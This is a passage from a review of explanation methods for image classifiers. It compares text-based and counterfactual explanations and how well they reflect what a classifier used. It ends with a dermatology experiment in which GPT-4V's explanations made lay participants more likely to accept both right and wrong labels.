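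3. Software generates an artificial picture, the concept image, that activates those six neurons as strongly as possible.
4. The classifier processes the concept image, and the linear formula translates the resulting features into CLIP's numbers.
5. TEXTER compares these numbers with about 130 candidate phrases and outputs the three closest. A language model, GPT-3.5, writes 100 of the phrases from the label alone. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL, writes the other 30 from the photograph and the label.

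For the cat, TEXTER's explanation was "whisker spots". For the person, it was "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression".

A made-up classifier with only two features shows why the methods disagree. In a photograph of a red-winged blackbird in a large reed bed, the red-patch feature is 1 and the reed feature is 3. The score for "red-winged blackbird" is 4 × red patch + 0.2 × reeds, so the patch contributes 4 and the reeds 0.6. TEXTER therefore picks the red-patch neuron and generates a concept image in which the red-patch feature is, say, 4 and the reed feature 1.

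| Phrase | Similarity to the photograph (Text-To-Concept) | Similarity to the concept image (TEXTER) |
|---|---|---|
| "red shoulder patch" | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| "reeds" | 0.95 | 0.24 |

Text-To-Concept chooses "reeds" because reeds fill the photograph, and TEXTER chooses the patch because the patch raised the score.

TEXTER's explanations can still misdescribe the classifier, partly because the concept image may not preserve what produced the label. When Yamauchi and colleagues ran concept images back through the classifiers, a vision transformer (a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches) gave 99% of them the original label, but one version of ResNet-50 did so for only 48%. The list of phrases may also omit the classifier's real reason, because both language models receive the label before they write and list reasons that would make sense for it. If a classifier had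 relied on a photographer's watermark, the list would probably not include it, and TEXTER would return the closest phrase available.

Most of the evidence for TEXTER comes from comparing its phrases with its own concept images. TEXTER did better than Text-To-Concept on that comparison, but it selects its phrases to match those images, so this result was almost guaranteed. When the researchers compared the phrases with the original photographs, Text-To-Concept did better for every classifier.

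The researchers also tested the phrases using the classifier's output. A separate program marked the region each phrase referred to, and the researchers gradually revealed those regions on a blank image while recording the label's score. With ResNet-18, TEXTER's phrases scored 0.508, Text-To-Concept's 0.476 and randomly chosen phrases 0.469. With ResNet-50, the figures were 0.490, 0.481 and 0.482. TEXTER's gains over random phrases are small, but the test is also imprecise. The researchers point out that "cat body" and "striped pattern" refer to largely the same pixels, so revealing them can't show which feature mattered.

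The same team later measured the link between a phrase and the score more directly. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, shift the classifier's features slightly in the direction that makes them more similar to a phrase, and calculate how the label's score responds:

influence = ∇g(z) · v

Here g is the label's score, ∇g(z) is its gradient, and v is the direction for the phrase, scaled to length 1. The new method, FaithTrace, outputs the phrases with the largest positive influence. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, the older methods produced phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", while FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage".

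By this measure, TEXTER's top phrase worked against the label 25% of the time with ResNet-50 and 62.5% of the time with a small vision transformer. Text-To-Concept's did so 39% and 49% of the time, and FaithTrace's about 4% with both. FaithTrace again has a built-in advantage because it selects phrases using the measure on which they are scored. TEXTER's result is more informative because the same team designed it to produce faithful text.

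However, a feature can have a negative influence even when the classifier doesn't count it against the label. In the blackbird example, "red shoulder patch" has an influence of +3.7 and "reeds" has an influence of −3.7, even though reeds slightly raise the score. Making the features more similar to "reeds" mainly removes some of the red patch, which lowers the score. The percentages may therefore overstate how often the phrases were wrong.

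### Building sentences from labelled neurons

Researchers can also caption individual neurons instead of matching words to a single summary of the photograph. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) does this for ResNet18, a small convolutional network. The system works backwards from the label's score to assign each neuron a share of it, then keeps the ten most influential neurons. For each one, an existing program called MILAN finds the training images that activate it most strongly and writes a short caption for what they share, such as "gushes of water". The system also records where in the photograph the neuron was active, using a grid of nine cells. GPT-4 then turns the captions and positions into a paragraph.

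GPT-4 receives this list and the label but not the photograph. The prompt asks it to summarise the list, though it could still add reasons that are typical of the label. Its explanations can be odd. For example, the explanation for a photograph labelled "lakeside" cited water in the lower half, but also "volcanoes and mountains" and "items with straight features". A person would be unlikely to give the last two reasons, but they come from neurons that the system had found influential.

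Errors can enter at each stage. The system may attribute the classifier's output to the wrong neurons, and MILAN's captions are sometimes inaccurate. GPT-4 can also misreport the list. Crowd workers found unsupported information in 8% of the texts and omissions in 44%, though some omissions are expected because the prompt asked for a summary.

To test faithfulness, the researchers asked annotators to read an explanation and pick, from a captioned list, up to five neurons they thought had most influenced the decision. The researchers then switched those neurons off and ran the classifier again. If the explanation had led the annotators to the right neurons, the label should often change. The comparison texts came from two generators trained on human-written sentences, including one that only writes captions.

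| Explanation | Label changed after switching off neurons | Average fall in the label's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from labelled neurons | 66% | 34 points |
| Captioning model | 20% | 6 points |
| Generator trained on human explanations | 19% | 7 points |

This is direct evidence that the neuron-based text refers to things that affected the label. The size of the gap is less certain, because these explanations reuse the wording of the neuron captions, which makes the right entries easier to find in the list. Another test removed that advantage by having annotators cover the parts of the photograph that each explanation mentioned, up to half of the image. The label changed 88% of the time with the neuron-based text, 60% with the other generator's text and 50% with the captions. The neuron-based texts are longer, though, so annotators may have covered more of the image. ResNet18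 also labelled only 41.4% of the test photographs correctly, and a more accurate classifier might give different results.

### Asking a vision-language model for the reason

The easiest way to get a textual explanation is to ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. A developer gives it the photograph and the classifier's label and asks why the label fits. This requires no extra training or collection of human-written sentences, and it works with any classifier because it doesn't need access to the classifier's internal numbers.

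For the same reason, it has the weakest tie to the classifier. Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph "red-winged blackbird", one because of the shoulder patch and the other because of the reeds. The vision-language model receives the same photograph and the same label in both cases, so it has no information that could distinguish them. For the classifier that relies on reeds, it might write:

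"The classifier labelled this bird a red-winged blackbird because of its glossy black body and the bright red patch on its shoulder."

The explanation describes the bird accurately. Suppose a researcher edits the photograph to check whether the classifier used the patch. Painting the patch black lowers the label's score only from 0.86 to 0.84, while replacing the reeds with a fence lowers it to 0.31. The patch is a good reason for the label, but the classifier barely used it. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) cites several studies in which plausible explanations led people to rely on wrong answers.

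*CAuSE* (2025) describes the same weakness in prompted vision-language models and instead starts its text generator from the classifier's internal numbers. This makes a faithful explanation possible but doesn't guarantee one. The 2016 bird-sentence generator also received the classifier's features but still described colours that were not there.

Developers can tie the explanation more closely to the classifier by also giving the vision-language model a heat map. The explanation then describes the classifier only if the map reflects the classifier and the words reflect the map. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) studied the second condition for text classifiers, where a heat map colours individual words. Readers rated GPT-3.5's descriptions highest, but some of them misreported the map. When explaining why a news article belonged under "business", GPT-3.5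 listed "group" and "growth" as important, although they had some of the lowest scores in the map. Descriptions built from fixed sentence templates matched the map, but readers found them less helpful.

The link between classifier and map is also weak for photographs, as Selvaraju and colleagues found when their test of Grad-CAM showed a low correlation. Even an accurate map gives only a location, so the vision-language model's account of which property mattered there is a guess. The sentence about the red patch still looks right if the map covers both the bird and the reeds around it.

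LangXAI, a system by Nguyen, Clement and colleagues (2024), gives GPT-4 Vision the photograph, a heat map, the classifier's label and the true label. The true label helps GPT-4 Vision comment on mistakes, but someone who uses a classifier on new photographs doesn't have it. To evaluate the system, one expert wrote texts for five examples of each task, and software measured how similar GPT-4 Vision's texts were to the expert's. The main score for image classification was 0.93 out of 1. This shows that GPT-4 Vision's texts are plausible, but the expert's texts could also be wrong about the classifier.

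Castellano, Miccoli and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to explain AI-generated art classification via Grad-CAM heatmaps*, used three vision-language models to explain a classifier that separates human-made from AI-generated artworks. Their prompt explained what the heat map was and included an example answer. InstructBLIP still often mistook the map for a thermal image, and once attributed the warm colours to the temperature of the artwork's surface. LLaVA-NeXT correctly identified the face and hair as the marked areas, but then suggested that the classifier "may have analyzed the lines and colors", a description that could apply to almost any picture.

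InstructBLIP scored 0.26 and LLaVA-NeXT 0.22 on an automatic measure of how well the text matched the image, although the researchers found LLaVA-NeXT's explanations more insightful. The image included the coloured heat map, so a text about warm colours may have matched it well. *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), which presents a similar system, acknowledges that the system's output depends on the model that writes the description and on the prompt.

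### When one model both classifies and explains

A vision-language model can also choose the label itself, so the same system produces both the label and the explanation. The explanation can still give a reason that did not affect the label.

In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) tested whether explanations were faithful, using questions about photographs. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A language model picks out the visual features that the explanation cites, and an image editor changes one of them, for example by turning a yellow traffic light green. The first model then answers and explains again. The explanation scores 1 for that feature if both the new answer and the new explanation fit the change, and 0 otherwise.

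Across 120 cases, average scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. By this test, even the best of the five models often cited features but did not respond consistently when those features changed. The scores depend on which language model plans the edits and judges the answers. With a different one, Gemini's score fell to 0.56. The test could also count it as a failure when a model that relied on several features reasonably kept its answer after only one of them changed.

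Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, tested whether image classification becomes less accurate when models also have to explain their answers. Four multimodal models received one or five labelled examples of each category and then classified a new image. They gave either the label alone or the label with an explanation, in formats that ranged from a plain sentence to formal logic. Overall accuracy was 93.8% with the label alone and about 93.6% with a plain sentence, the format a non-expert would want. It fell to 90.1% with formal logic, mostly because one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%.

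Another language model scored the explanations from 1 to 5. Plain sentences averaged 4.5 for mentioning only things visible in the image, but 3.7 for naming features that distinguished the chosen category from the alternatives. Some correct labels came with false explanations. For example, a model named a flower correctly but gave the wrong number of petals. The scoring model compared each explanation with the image but had no information about what the classifier had used, so it could give a high score to the unfaithful sentence about the blackbird's red patch. Of these two studies, only the one by Ding and colleagues tests whether the cited features affected the answer, and it doesn't cover ordinary classification.

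### Tests with non-experts

Few of these evaluations involved non-experts. Hendricks and colleagues chose experienced bird watchers because an average person probably wouldn't know which features distinguish a species. Yamauchi and colleagues assessed TEXTER with automatic scores and selected examples, and Castellano and colleagues judged their explanations themselves. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had a language model score whether explanations were accessible to non-expert users, and three researchers checked a sample.

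Wojciechowski and colleagues asked five non-experts, recruited through a crowd-working site, and five researchers who had published on explainable AI to rate 30 explanations each on a five-point scale. The non-experts rated the neuron-based texts more convincing (2.7) than the captions (2.0) or the other generator's texts (2.2), but harder to understand than the captions (3.2 against 3.7). They gave the neuron-based texts 2.9 for insight into the classifier's decision, and rated them lower than the researchers did on every question. Wojciechowski and colleagues note that the insight rating measures whether people feel they understand the classifier. The task did not include forward simulation to check whether they do.

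## Do counterfactual explanations serve non-experts better than heat maps?

Heat maps often don't show which property of a region mattered to the classifier, and a sentence that names a property may name the wrong one. A counterfactual explanation, whether an edited picture or a sentence, starts from a change to the image that the classifier responded to. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) that counterfactual explanations complement heat maps by revealing which changes a classifier responds to most strongly.

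### The smallest change that flips the label

The basic problem is to find a changed image x′ that solves:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = t

Here x is the original image, f is the classifier, t is a label other than the one f gave x, and d measures how much the two images differ.

The made-up classifier from earlier scores "red-winged blackbird" as 4 × red patch + 0.2 × reeds, and the photograph has a red-patch feature of 1 and a reed feature of 3. In this example, "common grackle" always scores 3.

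| Change | Size of change | Blackbird score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.6 | Red-winged blackbird |
| Remove all the reeds | 3 | 4.0 | Red-winged blackbird |
| Fade the patch from 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 | Common grackle |

Removing every reed doesn't change the label, but fading the patch by more than 0.4 does. The counterfactual therefore identifies the patch and, unlike a heat map, shows how much it has to fade to change the label.

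A real photograph contains many thousands of numbers, so software has to search for the change. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the standard method, Min-Edit, which adjusts the pixels step by step to make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (pₜ(x′) − q)² + Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

The first term is small when pₜ(x′), the probability of label t, is close to a chosen target q. The second adds up the changes to all the pixels, and λ sets the balance between the two.

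The smallest change that flips a label is often useless as an explanation because people can't see it. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high consists of 150,528 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. If changing any one of them by a single step can lower the label's score by 0.0001, changing all of them by one step can lower it by about 15, which could easily flip the label. Larger pixel changes may be visible but can produce images that look like nothing in the real world. Many methods therefore require x′ to resemble real images, or allow only changes that people can name, such as adding stripes.

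People don't look for the smallest change either. In the same work, 42 people used an editing tool to correct handwritten digits that a classifier had mislabelled, such as a 5 it had read as a 3, and five others did the same with sketches of objects. They made larger, meaningful edits that brought the image closer to a typical example of the right label. Similarly, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that, for data other than images, 20 crowd workers preferred the counterfactual closest to the original in only 64% of cases. A good counterfactual for a non-expert may need to change more than the minimum required to change the classifier's label.

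### Edited X-rays

*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) built such exaggeration into a method for medical non-experts. Its classifier, a version of AlexNet, labelled chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy and was right on 91.7% of test images. The main sign of pneumonia in these X-rays is cloudy lungs. Cloudy and clear lungs appear in the same place in the image, so a heat map may look much the same for both labels.

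The method trains networks to turn an X-ray with one label into an X-ray with the other:

1. One network, a generator, learns to make healthy lungs look diseased, and a second generator learns the reverse.
2. Two further networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated X-rays from real ones. The generators have to fool them, which pushes the edited X-rays towards realism.
3. Each X-ray goes through one generator and then back through the other. The more the result differs from the original, the larger the penalty, which discourages unnecessary changes.
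4. A generator also incurs a penalty if it alters an X-ray that already belongs to the class it is meant to produce.
5. The classifier labels every edited X-ray, and the generator incurs a penalty unless the classifier gives the opposite label with near certainty.

The last step ties the picture to the classifier. For a healthy X-ray edited to show pneumonia, the penalty is:

(p(healthy) − 0)² + (p(pneumonia) − 1)²

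If the classifier gives the edited X-ray a 30% probability of pneumonia, the penalty is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. At 90%, it falls to 0.02. Mertes and colleagues wanted differences that a lay person could see, so they did not aim for a probability just over 50%, which would have kept the edit closer to the smallest one that changes the classification.

The edited X-rays changed the classifier's label 94.7% of the time, compared with 37.8% for the same system without the classifier's penalty. A changed label doesn't prove that every visible edit mattered, because the generators are also trained against the discriminators and may add typical signs of disease that don't affect the classifier's output.

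### How non-experts did with the X-rays

Mertes and colleagues tested the method on 118 crowd workers. Only eight had experience in healthcare, but 43 had some experience with AI. Each person saw edited X-rays, LIME maps or maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a label's score back through the network to the pixels. For each of 12 X-rays, participants gave their own diagnosis and then predicted the classifier's, which was wrong for half of the X-rays. A slider blended the original X-ray into the explanation, and participants learned the classifier's answer after each prediction.

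At the end, participants wrote what they thought the classifier used to predict pneumonia and to predict healthy lungs. Annotators gave these descriptions a mental-model score from 0 to 2, with full marks for mentioning cloudiness and clarity. Participants also rated their trust and satisfaction. The table shows the advantage of the edited X-rays in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally a large effect.

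| Outcome | Advantage over LRP | Advantage over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's label | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Mental-model score | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | Not significant |

The gain in prediction is very large, but leakage probably accounts for part of it. Participants could see the explanation while they predicted the classifier's label, and it always moved towards the opposite label. If the lungs grew clearer as the slider moved, the label must have been pneumonia. A participant could learn this rule from the feedback without working out which features of the original X-ray the classifier used. The heat maps gave no such clue, because they left out the regions that counted against the label. The researchers had removed those regions after people in a pilot study found them confusing.

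The written descriptions are better evidence of understanding. People with heat maps often named parts of the body, such as the abdomen, spine or armpits, instead of cloudiness. However, the annotators assumed, based on how the training images were labelled, that cloudiness was the classifier's main cue. If the classifier also used something outside the lungs, a participant who correctly said so would have received no credit.

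Mertes and colleagues report that LIME users trusted the system about as much as people who saw edited X-rays, even though the LIME users predicted its answers less well and described it less accurately. They conclude that this trust might not be justified. However, the two groups' trust may have differed. The paper gives a test statistic of −0.29, which would mean nearly identical ratings, but a p-value of 0.07, which would mean a noticeable gap that just missed significance, so at least one figure must be wrong. Higher trust was not clearly desirable anyway, since the classifier was wrong on half of the X-rays participants saw.

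The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the heat maps helped or harmed participants. Its images also suited the counterfactual method, which Mertes and colleagues recommend where texture distinguishes the labels and haven't tested where the presence or position of an object matters. The method also needs a separate model for every pair of labels, so a classifier of 200 bird species would need 19,900 models.

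### Changes expressed in words

A written counterfactual avoids the difficulty of producing a convincing picture. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) introduces CounTEX, which scores each concept in a list by how much of it to add to or remove from the image to get a different label. Like Text-To-Concept, CounTEX translates the classifier's features into CLIP's, but it also trains a second network to translate them back.

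The method first finds a direction for each concept. For stripes, it takes CLIP's numbers for "a photo of striped object" and subtracts those for "a photo of object". It then looks for weights w that satisfy:

f_top(g_inv(g_proj(z) + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ)) = t

Here z is the classifier's features for the photograph, g_proj translates them into CLIP's numbers, and vᵢ is the direction for concept i. g_inv translates the changed numbers back into features, which f_top, the last part of the classifier, turns into a label. The search keeps the total change small and favours using few concepts. The sign of a weight shows whether more of the concept (positive) or less of it (negative) would move the label towards t.

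In one example, a classifier had mistaken a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros. CounTEX gave "water" the highest positive score and "field" the most negative one, meaning that with more water and less field, the label would have been hippopotamus. Kim and colleagues then used an image generator to replace the background with water while keeping the animal, and the classifier's label changed to hippopotamus. Most of the rhinoceroses in its training photographs stood in fields, while the hippopotamuses were often in water. A heat map could have marked the background, but it would not have shown that water was missing.

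This edit tests the explanation directly, but only for one photograph. For the larger evaluation, Kim and colleagues used lists of the attributes that distinguish animal and bird species. CounTEX ranked an attribute found only in the target species above one found only in the original species 73% to 81% of the time, compared with 58% to 71% for an earlier method that learns concepts from example images. These lists describe the animals, not the classifier, so a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on other attributes would score badly. The evaluation did not include users.

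Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, found that CounTEX worked poorly on more varied photographs. They used CounTEX and their own method, DeX, to explain a classifier that labels photographs as private or public. CounTEX often changed more than 50 concepts at once, far too many for a readable sentence. Only 15% to 35% of the terms in its top three concepts referred to something in the photograph, compared with 75% to 77% for DeX.

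DeX draws its concepts from the photograph itself. One AI model describes the image, another reduces the description to short tags, and DeX tries removing every combination of up to three tags. It removes a tag by subtracting that tag's direction from the numbers that represent the image, without producing an edited picture. For a photograph of a driving licence, one combination whose removal changed the label from private to public was "license, woman, issuing agency".

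DeX found at least one such combination for 99% of the private images in one collection and 92% in another. But a change of label is weak evidence that the removed concept mattered. When Baia and Cavallaro made 200 random changes to each image's numbers, at least one flipped the label for 22% of the images in the first collection and 46% in the second. Requiring the classifier to be at least 70% confident in the new label reduced these figures to 3% and 26%. DeX prioritizes combinations that produce confident changes, which filters out many accidental flips but not all. The tags can also omit the real reason. In one case, the description included six people around a table, but the tags did not. Baia and Cavallaro did not test DeX with users either.

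### When people and the classifier disagree about the change

V-CECE, by Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), connects the two forms by turning named edits into pictures. It finds an image with the other label that contains similar objects, then works out the minimal additions, removals and replacements needed to turn the original image's list of objects into that image's list. An image generator makes these edits one at a time until the classifier's label changes.

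Spanos and colleagues applied this to driving scenes that a classifier had labelled "stop" or "move". They showed 31 people the sequence of edited images and asked at which step the label should change from "stop" to "move", and whether the image looked right. They collected no information about the participants' backgrounds, so the group may have included experts.

| Classifier | Edits before it changed its label | Edits before people would change it | Images that looked right |
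|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, a convolutional network | 5.2 | 2.2 | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model | 2.2 | 1.3 | 81% |

In one scene, the first edit removed a car that blocked the road. People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed that the driver could now move, but DenseNet changed its label only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building. Spanos and colleagues take this as a sign that DenseNet doesn't use the concepts a person would. DenseNet may instead have reacted to flaws the image generator introduced.

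Either way, the result shows that a counterfactual made of familiar objects may be easy for non-experts to read and still misrepresent a classifier that relies on patterns with no everyday name. Participants judged when the label should change rather than predicting when it would, so the study doesn't measure whether the edits helped them understand the classifier. It also didn't compare the edits with heat maps.

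### Turning a counterfactual into a story

A counterfactual alone can be puzzling. One classifier labelled a photograph of a lighthouse "missile", and blurring a cloud changed the label, but this doesn't explain what the cloud had to do with missiles. In *Tell Me a Story!*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to suggest an explanation. Software divided the image into named segments and blurred them one at a time to find one that changed the label. GPT-4 received the name of that segment, the labels before and after, and a written description of the photograph, and wrote a short narrative called a CFstory. For the lighthouse, it suggested that the cloud might look like the trail of a missile launch.

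The researchers showed six misclassified photographs to crowd workers without training in data science and analysed 492 responses from 82 of them. For each photograph, the workers wrote two lines about what might have caused the mistake, then compared their account with GPT-4's. In 75.4% of cases, they found GPT-4's narrative at least as convincing as their own. The figure was 66.8% when GPT-4 received the description and the wrong label but no counterfactual.

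Martens and colleagues compare both figures with 50%, but both include ties. If raters had chosen at random between "better", "equal" and "worse", about 67% of their answers would have counted in GPT-4's favour. The narratives written without a counterfactual did no better than that, and including one raised the figure by about nine percentage points.

More importantly, the raters judged how plausible the explanations were. The blurring test had established that the cloud affected the label, but GPT-4 only guessed that its resemblance to a missile trail was the reason. The cloud might equally have mattered because of its brightness or outline. Raters had no way to check the guess, and they did not have to predict how the classifier would label another photograph.

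Martens and colleagues tested comprehension in a separate survey about credit decisions. People answered more questions correctly with narratives based on feature scores than with a chart of those scores. The result does not cover counterfactuals or images.

### Predicting labels for new photographs

Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, ran a test that avoids the leakage in the X-ray study. Their explanations, called fault-lines, give the smallest set of concepts that must be added or removed to change the classifier's label to another one. To change "goat" to "sheep", for example, the fault-line adds wool and removes the beard and horns. The system finds its concepts by grouping similar patches of training images. It searches for the smallest set by changing the classifier's internal numbers, so it doesn't need to produce a realistic edited image.

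The full system also chooses which alternative label to explain. A user who doubts that the classifier can recognise a person might see why it chose "woman" over "deer", while one who doubts only that it can tell women from men would see why it chose "woman" over "man". The system learned to make these choices from earlier users' answers to questions about the classifier. The "ToM" in the name stands for "theory of mind", the researchers' term for this modelling of the user's beliefs.

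The non-experts came from a university psychology department's volunteer pool and had no background in computer vision. They studied 25 photographs, each shown with the label that the classifier VGG-16 had given it. Most groups also saw one type of explanation. All participants then saw eight new photographs without labels or explanations and had to identify the label VGG-16 would give each one. Akula and colleagues call the score justified trust, but the task is a form of forward simulation. Random guessing would have scored 6.6%.

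| Explanation during the study phase | Justified trust |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% |
| LIME | 46.1% |
| TCAV, which scores concepts but is not counterfactual | 49.7% |
| CVE, which swaps in regions from another photograph | 50.9% |
| Fault-lines | 69.1% |
| CX-ToM (fault-lines chosen for the user) | 72.1% |

Counterfactual form alone does not explain these differences. CVE is counterfactual but scored only about five points higher than LIME and about one point higher than TCAV. The large gain came with fault-lines, which combine counterfactuals with concepts people can recognise. Choosing the fault-line to suit the user added another three points.

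The size of the gain is uncertain because each group had only 12 people. The researchers also removed poor concepts and fault-lines by hand, so participants saw a cleaner set than the system would produce alone. In a repeat with another classifier, ResNet-50, CX-ToM scored 58.3%, LIME 26.9% and Grad-CAM 21.6%, but each group had only four people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* criticises an earlier study of fault-lines by members of the same team for similar reasons, and suggests that its training task may have disadvantaged the other methods.

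### Where the advantage over heat maps holds

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* reviews two other tests with images, whose results are less encouraging. In a test of CVE by its developers, 26 people scored 77.8% with counterfactual regions, 74.3% with ordinary highlighted regions and 71.1% with no explanation, but the differences were not significant by the usual standard. Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people draw everyday objects for a classifier to recognise. When the classifier failed, people rated their understanding of it higher if they saw drawings of the object it had missed, but not if they saw similar drawings of other objects, a simple kind of counterfactual.

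The best-supported advantage over heat maps is therefore a narrow one, for counterfactuals shown as pictures. Edited X-rays helped lay people say what a classifier looked for when the evidence was a texture that a heat map could only locate. Fault-lines also helped people predict labels for new photographs better than heat maps did, but the groups tested were very small. Fault-lines consist of image patches that researchers can also describe in words, so the results don't show whether the pictorial or the verbal form helped. The evidence on text-only counterfactuals consists of automatic scores and raters' opinions of GPT-4's stories. A direct test would give one group the edited photograph, another a sentence describing the same edit and a third a heat map, then ask all three to predict the classifier's labels for new images.

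It is also unclear whether counterfactuals help people decide when to reject a label. Mertes and colleagues collected participants' own diagnoses but did not report whether the explanations improved them, and Akula and colleagues measured only how well people predicted the classifier's output. A study outside image classification gives some reason for caution. Van der Waa and colleagues tested explanations of insulin advice and found that counterfactuals did not improve people's knowledge of the subject, and that people followed the advice even when it was wrong. The question is also open for medical experts. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves to future work whether clinicians find its edited images useful for checking a classifier.

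## Do written explanations help lay people judge whether the classifier is right?

A textual explanation could help a lay person by giving a good reason to accept a right label or by exposing a wrong one. The raters who liked GPT-4's story about the lighthouse and the missile already knew that the classifier had made a mistake. People who use a classifier don't have that information, so a convincing reason for a wrong label may lead them to accept it.

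### The skin-lesion experiment

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 623 people with no medical background. Participants decided whether photographs of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They first took a short lesson on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a diameter larger than a pencil eraser, and evolution over time.

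Each person then judged 12 photographs from a pool of 82. Half showed melanomas and half moles, with equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. The classifier, a vision transformer, was right on ten of the 12. The researchers selected photographs to produce this ratio, which is close to the classifier's normal accuracy, but did not alter its predictions.

Participants saw one of four kinds of help:

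- the classifier's label and its confidence, with no explanation
- a Grad-CAM heat map
- three similar photographs from the training set that had the same label as the prediction
- a few bullet points written by GPT-4 Vision (GPT-4V)

GPT-4V received the photograph and the classifier's label, with a prompt to explain the diagnosis to a lay person using the ABCDE rule and to list only the criteria it was certain of. Its explanations were therefore not tied to how the classifier reached the label, and they supported the label whether it was right or wrong.

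No group saw text together with a heat map, so the experiment can compare the two forms but can't show whether people would do better with both.

Half of the participants first judged each photograph without help, then saw the classifier's prediction and any explanation, and answered again. The other half had this help from the start. Only the first half gave unaided answers, so the changes in accuracy below come from them.

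### Text made people accept more labels, right and wrong

Participants judged 69.7% of the photographs correctly without help and 75.8% with it, averaged over the four conditions. The table shows the change in accuracy for each condition, in percentage points.

| Shown to participants | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
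| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 with the same main figures. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, reports a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21% with text. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) also reports the loss of 14.6 points with the prediction alone.

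Because there were only two possible answers, the 21.1-point fall is also a 21.1-point rise in over-reliance. Compared with the prediction alone, text raised people's acceptance of right labels by 4.8 points and of wrong labels by 6.5 points. If people had used the text to tell right labels from wrong ones, they would have accepted fewer of the wrong ones.

The evidence for an effect of text is weaker than it looks in the table. Neither the 4.8-point nor the 6.5-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.183 and p = 0.108). The total swing between right and wrong predictions was significantly larger with text (34.5 points) than with the prediction alone (23.2 points, p = 0.032). But that result would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, because the researchers compared three kinds of explanation with the prediction alone.

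Still, the four conditions come in the same order in both columns. The more a kind of help raised accuracy when the classifier was right, the more it lowered accuracy when the classifier was wrong. One would expect this if the explanations mainly changed how readily people accepted a label. Accuracy with Grad-CAM was close to accuracy with the prediction alone, whether the classifier was right or wrong, so the heat maps did not help people catch mistakes but did little extra harm.

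### Did text help on average because the classifier was mostly right?

One could reply that text did its job, since people who saw it improved most overall. How much weight this deserves depends on how often the classifier is right. If p is the share of photographs it labels correctly, the average change in accuracy is:

change = p × gain when right − (1 − p) × loss when wrong

In this experiment, p was 10/12:

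text: 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1 ≈ +7.7 points

prediction alone: 10/12 × 8.6 − 2/12 × 14.6 ≈ +4.7 points

The table below applies the same formula to better and worse classifiers, assuming the effects on right and wrong labels stay constant. The results are rough estimates calculated from the reported figures, not findings of the study.

| Classifier is right on | Change with text | Change with prediction alone |
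|---|---|---|
| 90% of photographs | +10.0 | +6.3 |
| 83% (as in the experiment) | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 58% | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |

On these assumptions, text gives a higher average than the prediction alone as long as the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time. But compared with having no classifier, text helps people only when the classifier is right more than about 61% of the time, and the prediction alone helps only above about 63%. Text therefore gives the higher average whenever the classifier is accurate enough to be worth using, which supports the reply.

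The assumption that the effects are constant is doubtful, though. The loss figures come from only two photographs per person and depend on how hard those photographs were. People might also grow more suspicious of a classifier that was often wrong, which would change both columns. Even in the experiment, the lead of about three points over the prediction alone was not significant (p = 0.102).

A more serious problem with the reply is that people can raise their average accuracy just by accepting more labels, as Ben did with the bird photographs. A person who accepted every label in this experiment would have scored 83.3%, compared with the 75.8% that participants averaged with help. In an interview with Zewe for *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, attributes the lay people's improvement to greater reliance on the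 model, which happened to be very good at this task.

If the only aim is to raise average accuracy and the classifier is good, it would be simpler to let the classifier decide. People are useful when they catch its mistakes, but with every kind of help they caught fewer than they would have by judging alone.

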